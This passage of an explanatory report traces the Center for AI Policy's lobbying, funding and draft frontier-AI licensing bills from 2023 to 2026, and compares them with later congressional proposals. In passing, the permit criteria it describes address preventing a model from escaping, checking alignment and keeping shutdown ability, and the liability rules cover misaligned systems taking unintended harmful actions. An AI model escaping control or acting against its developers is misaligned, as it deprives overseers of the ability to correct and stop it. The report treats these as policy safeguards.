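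The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also worked mainly through research. ARI, the advocacy group co-founded by former congressman Brad Carson, was more like CAIP because it also lobbied Congress. In a lobbying report published by the U.S. Senate (2024), Douglass Calidas declared $230,000 in expenses for the third quarter of that year. The report is probably ARI's, since Calidas ran its government affairs work. If so, ARI spent nearly three times CAIP's quarterly average.

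The group with aims closest to CAIP's was the CAIS Action Fund, formed in July 2023 as the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, lists two employees and revenue of $718,870 for that year. The fund's method differed from CAIP's. Varun Krovi, the fund's head of government relations, told the Associated Press in 2024 that answering technical questions built trust because lobbyists were not asking an office to back or oppose a particular bill. Green-Lowe held nearly the opposite view, that offices needed to be told exactly what to do.

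Industry lobbyists also used the educational approach. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that most of them wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown, and that they pointed to the lack of legislation as a success. Explaining the technology without asking for a bill suits a company that is content with no new law, but a group that wants a law eventually has to ask for one. Krovi's method could therefore prepare Congress for CAIP's requests but could not replace them.

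### The scale of industry lobbying

CAIP was one of many organisations that began lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023. In *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, an article for TIME, Henshall (2024) reported that 451 organisations lobbied on AI that year, up from 158 the year before. Of these, 334 were doing so for the first time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund.

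The figures come from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. It searched disclosure forms for "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so the figures include companies such as Visa that had long lobbied on other matters and had begun to mention AI. Two congressional staffers told Henshall that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that AI came up much more often. The rise therefore includes existing lobbyists who had taken up AI as well as new ones.

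*Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, gives a higher count of 566 organisations because it also covers related issues such as self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. Public Citizen found that 85% of the lobbyists worked for corporations or corporate-aligned trade groups.

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023, at least a hundred times what CAIP reported for its first quarter. The companies do not have to disclose how much of this concerned AI. The CAIS Action Fund spent $80,000 in the whole year. One staffer told Henshall that the technology companies were by far the best at lobbying because they could afford people with more experience and better connections. Several sources also said that companies supporting regulation in public asked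 for voluntary or very permissive rules in private.

### The charge of serving industry

Many of the critics in Bordelon's October article thought the real problem was the agenda of the people worried about catastrophe. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also expected licensing to entrench a few leading companies, because only they could afford to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He warned that Congress would give AI only one burst of attention and could use it on the wrong problem. CAIP's founders also thought time was short, but they saw this as a reason to put catastrophe first.

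Other critics objected to how the fellows were paid. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, and the foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows with such backing to work on AI laws. Lazzaro (2023), in the Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, went further and described the influence as covert. That was too strong for the fellowships, since Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. But David Skaggs, a former congressman, thought the arrangement obscured where the money came from.

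Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it also valued "ideological diversity". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that rules for frontier models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals, because the rules would not cover the rivals' less dangerous systems.

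Levine's answer depends on which developers a law covers. It was a poor defence of CAIP's first outline, which covered many small developers, but a better one after Larsen's concessions. Also, not all the leading companies wanted licences. Altman and Microsoft supported licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners".

When Bordelon wrote about CAIP and CAIS in early 2024, he again focused on their funders' ties to the industry. By lobbying in its own name for a published proposal, CAIP answered the complaint about hidden influence, but not Raji's concern about who could afford a licence. Green-Lowe later wrote that by building relationships with journalists, CAIP had shifted their attention from the movement's funding to its policies, though he gave no count of articles to support this.

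By the spring of 2024, industry opposition was a more immediate problem for CAIP than the accusation that it was helping industry. IBM and Meta were leading a campaign that presented AI as a business opportunity and warned that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. CAIP published its draft bill in April. That month, Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House AI Task Force, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path".

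## From outline to draft bill, and what came of it

CAIP posted the full text of its bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, on 11 March 2024 and announced it to the press four weeks later. CAIP's web page for the text, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), connected the bill to a 284-page action plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had studied AI risks for the State Department. CAIP invited congressional offices to use all of the bill or only the parts they liked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was one of the few outsiders to go through it section by section. In *RTFB*, he described most of its provisions and argued with many of them.

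### How the 2024 draft worked

The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the President would appoint and the Senate confirm. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern:

- **Low concern:** systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Their developers had no duties.
- **Medium concern:** systems at or above 10^24 FLOP. Developers had to register their training plans in advance and test the system every month. If it scored 80% on any of several benchmarks, they had to stop training and report it, because it now counted as high-concern.
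- **High concern:** systems with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or with capabilities at or near the frontier. Developers needed permits.
- **Extremely high concern:** a category that the agency would define within a year. It had 30 months to decide what developers must prove before deploying such a system.

A high-concern project would need separate permits for its hardware, for training, for possessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deployment. The developer would have to apply again after substantially changing the model. Three officials, chosen at random from a pool of "AI Judges", would score the developer's plans and decide each application within 60 days, with help from technical evaluators. For a training permit, they would consider how well the developer could predict the system's capabilities, whether it would halt if the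 predictions failed, and how it would stop the model from escaping. For deployment, they would look for evidence that the system was aligned and that the developer could monitor it and shut it down. They could also demand outside audits or insurance. A developer who was refused a permit could go to an appeals board and then to court.

The liability rules imposed a duty of care on developers and made them strictly liable for harm unless they had made an error in good faith. Victims and the government could both sue, courts could award punitive damages, and a developer could not argue in its defense that the misalignment had been unforeseeable. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit was a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

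The agency would track high-performance AI chips, as in the 2023 outline. In an emergency, the President could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or stop frontier development. These powers would lapse after a year unless Congress extended them.

### What the draft did about the objections of 2023

Larsen had promised his critics tiers, a fast track and an exemption for existing models, and the draft contained all three. The new limit would also have made the Llama 2 models, which had caused most of the argument, low-concern. Even the largest fell just below it. But on 18 April, nine days after CAIP's announcement, Meta released Llama 3. Its 70-billion-parameter version had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer of a similar model would at least have had to register it.

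The fast-track form was less than two pages long. CAIP's examples of eligible systems now included image generators, which had worried one of the 2023 critics, but still no language models. Mowshowitz wanted eligibility to depend on what a system could do rather than what its developer planned to use it for, because an image generator can take instructions in ordinary language and may be very capable.

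The bill exempted open models from application fees, required officials to weigh the benefits of open development and forbade automatic rejections. But officials would still have scored each model on whether its developer could trace its use, prevent harmful modifications and shut it down, none of which is possible after the weights are published. Mowshowitz counted five of eight deployment criteria that an open model was bound to fail. He concluded that the bill effectively, though not explicitly, made high-concern open models illegal, a result he agreed with. For the developers who had argued with Larsen, the draft still contained a ban, but with a different threshold.

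The bill left most of the permit criteria to the agency, which gave critics who distrusted the regulator more to complain about than before. Officials would score an applicant's "reputation", among other things. Mowshowitz warned that officials could use this to lock out newcomers, or to refuse a permit to someone the government disliked, such as Elon Musk.

### Supporters and opponents of the draft

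Mowshowitz supported the bill's main structure. He thought "any sane regulatory regime" would monitor chips and training runs, require permits for dangerous models, penalize people who knowingly broke the rules and protect whistleblowers. He was less sure about the agency's discretion and the emergency powers, though he could think of no better way to stop a dangerous project quickly.

His main complaint was that CAIP had made some requirements too strict and left others blank. He thought the medium tier's threshold of 10^24 FLOP was too low. He wanted fixed safety requirements instead of points, because a company might spend heavily on a model without knowing what score would earn it a permit. The penalties also gave developers who expected to be refused a reason not to apply, since training without ever asking for a permit was only a misdemeanour, whereas training after a refusal was a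 felony.

Opponents objected to the whole idea. Mowshowitz quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint" but gave no legal argument in that remark. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career and pointed to the section on how the agency would make rules.

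That section let the agency skip the usual waiting period before a rule took effect if the delay would be dangerous. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could issue it again after changing a threshold or penalty by 20%. A court could overturn a stricter definition only if the agency had exceeded its authority, or if there was clear and convincing evidence that overturning it would pose no major security risk. Mowshowitz defended most of this but thought the 20% provision should be removed. Chilson was right about that provision at least, since it would have let officials get around a vote of Congress with a small edit.

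A reader of *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, called the section a "one-way ratchet" because the agency could tighten its rules almost freely but had to justify loosening them. This reader counted at least 50 measures with no precedent in federal law and expected that there were good reasons most of them had never been tried. Another reader asked where the diplomacy was. Larsen's 2023 letter had called for an international agreement, but the draft's main measure concerning other countries was a request that developers keep their models out of places without adequate safety laws.

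The reaction was mixed among people who knew how bills were made. Mowshowitz showed the text to an acquaintance who worked on unrelated political causes and thought it was professionally drafted. The acquaintance objected most to creating a new agency, because an existing department would already have staff and enforcement experience.

### The 2025 revision

CAIP published a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. By then, Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Green-Lowe described the revision as "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law.

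Under the new draft, a developer would hire independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards were adequate. A small federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said in a press release that this added "a second pair of eyes". The government therefore kept its veto over new models, and the change was mainly that auditors would do the first and most laborious part of the examination. Auditors who want a developer's business have a reason to be lenient, so the plan's success would have depended heavily on whether the office could recruit people able to spot a poor audit.

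| | 2023 outline | 2024 draft bill | 2025 draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any model that meets one of several criteria, such as 70% on MMLU or one trillion training tokens | Registration and monthly tests from 10^24 FLOP; permits for high-concern systems | General-purpose systems from developers that spend at least $1 billion on training |
| Who approves | A federal authority | Panels of three officials in a new agency | Private auditors, then a small federal office |
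| Liability | Strict, above $100 million in tangible damage | Strict, except for good-faith errors; private and government suits | A standard of care; government suits, and private suits by groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Hardware | A registry of advanced chips, their owners and uses | Hardware permits and tracking of high-performance chips | Security and customer checks at the largest data centres; reports from wholesalers that sell 100 or more AI chips in a quarter |
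| Emergency powers | The regulator can halt dangerous projects | The President can halt frontier AI for up to a year | The government can intervene under set procedures and must compensate innocent parties |

The narrower scope was the largest change. If the 2023 outline did set a cost limit of about $10 million, CAIP raised it a hundredfold, to $1 billion, in under two years. No independent developer working on a copy of an open model would have come near the new limit, so the revision fully addressed the main complaint on LessWrong.

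It also created the opposite danger, because if algorithms improved as fast as Larsen assumed in 2023, a model that cost $1 billion to train in 2025 would cost about $10 million in 2030, even if chips became no cheaper. The draft let the head of the new office update the technical thresholds to keep up, but the law would have worked only if officials did so regularly.

Green-Lowe said that CAIP was asking for as much as Congress would listen to. When its lobbyists mentioned a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staffers gave them "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. When they proposed mandatory audits, they got further meetings with more senior staff. CAIP did not advocate a pause in 2025, but it still wanted the government to know who owned the chips and data centres so that it could impose one. This was close to what Larsen had meant by a "stop button", but expressed in less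 alarming language.

### What CAIP counted as its results

In his May 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe reported 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 appearances in mainstream media. Nobody outside CAIP appears to have audited these figures.

The number of meetings is impressive for about six full-time staff, but it comes to only about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members. When Green-Lowe says that CAIP met most of the staffers responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, he must mean either a fairly small circle of important offices or only the later months.

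Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, but none of the bills passed. The edits gave a safety office more power, protected the financial independence of safety officials, or assigned new powers to an agency that could use them well. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington's rules of discretion. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim.

CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted its support in their press releases. In CAIP's last newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus listed eight endorsed bills that had not become law. One would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies, and another would have required exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced chips.

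The most ambitious was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which grew out of a framework by Mitt Romney and three other senators. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), it would have set up a review office and prohibited companies from deploying risky models. Its sponsors introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Green-Lowe noted that it dealt with people misusing AI to make weapons of mass destruction but not with misaligned systems, which had been CAIP's other main concern from the start.

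Green-Lowe blamed the failure of the edited bills on a Congress that passed "almost nothing". A reader replied that Congress had passed many bills inside larger packages. Kraus's list of AI-related laws from the period supports the reader. It includes two defence authorisation acts, a reform of nuclear licensing and the law that threatened TikTok with a ban. Congress could evidently pass technology measures when enough members cared about them, so a slow session explains only part of the failure. Green-Lowe conceded elsewhere in the appeal that binding rules of any kind for AI developers were at the edge of what Congress would discuss.

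Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed, later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask whether they had kept their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed wording from CAIP's candidate questionnaire. CAIP also submitted fifteen proposals for the 2026 defence and spending bills, some at the invitation of congressional offices, but it ran out of money while those bills were still in progress.

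### The loss of funding

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours recruiting each employee but only about one hour raising that person's salary. He expected this to continue, so he expanded CAIP. By January 2025 it had ten staff and needed about $1.6 million a year. Then its funding fell by more than half, and in May it had about $150,000 left, roughly one month's costs.

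Green-Lowe said that CAIP's reputation among AI safety donors had "quietly plummeted" and that none of them had given him a specific criticism. He later argued that the grantmakers were mostly former researchers who undervalued political work and judged applications by intuition, without written scoring criteria. This may well explain why lobbying received so little money overall, but not the sudden fall, because the same people presumably had the same habits in 2024, when CAIP's income was growing.

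The funders gave brief but substantive reasons. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that it admired CAIP's policy work but doubted its political skill. It found CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still below the high standard it applied to 501(c)(4) groups, for which money was scarce. It also said that several other advocacy organisations were now doing good work. Longview Philanthropy said that its donors could not fund all the promising projects it had. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP would blur its message about extinction to gain influence, which Green-Lowe denied.

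A former CAIP staff member thought the organisation had made real mistakes by hiring too quickly and putting people in jobs that did not suit them, and that disagreements about strategy had contributed to the early departure of two founding members. Readers of the appeal suggested that press coverage of billionaire funding had scared donors away, or that donors with investments in AI companies did not want to slow those companies down. The reader who suggested the second explanation was unsure of it, and pointed out that Tallinn had funded CAIP despite having invested early in Anthropic.

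Competition from newer groups, together with doubts about CAIP's skill, fits the timing best. In 2023, donors who wanted to fund lobbying on catastrophic risk had few groups to choose from, but by 2025 they had several, some with more experienced leaders.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. On its donation page, CAIP says a small reserve still pays for confidential reviews of important federal bills and for a network of volunteers. It would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000, to reopen properly. The page had not changed by August 2026.

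### The federal proposals of 2026

A year after CAIP closed, the federal government began to restrict the release of frontier models without a new law. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system that followed "de facto licensing". Green-Lowe had written in 2025 that the government had no legal authority to step in during an AI emergency, but officials found they could interpret an existing power broadly. A later administration could drop the policy just as easily, which was his argument for going to Congress.

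By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. CAIP had called for that last power since 2023. Putting the regulator in an existing department is closer to what Mowshowitz's acquaintance advised than to CAIP's 2024 draft.

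Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles CAIP's original demand, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. CAIP had tried to do much the same by ruling out the defence that misalignment was unforeseeable. The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. These measures go further than CAIP's 2025 bill, although most would not start for 18 months.

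The FRONTIER Act is more like CAIP's 2025 revision. Under the July 2026 version, summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government would license private verification organisations, and every very large frontier developer would have to retain one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the summary and the bill's text on her official website. Jay Obernolte, who had opposed licences for frontier AI in 2024, introduces the bill in the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). He could support it without contradicting himself because it licenses the auditors, not the models.

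None of the three proposals was law on 4 December 2026.

These bills resemble CAIP's drafts, but the same ideas had reached Congress by other routes, so the resemblance does not show that CAIP influenced them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Anthropic plan for tests like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states increasingly agree on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess similar documents. By 2026 CAIP had hardly any staff to promote its own version. It still offered to review federal bills in confidence, so any contribution it made to these bills may be known only to their sponsors.
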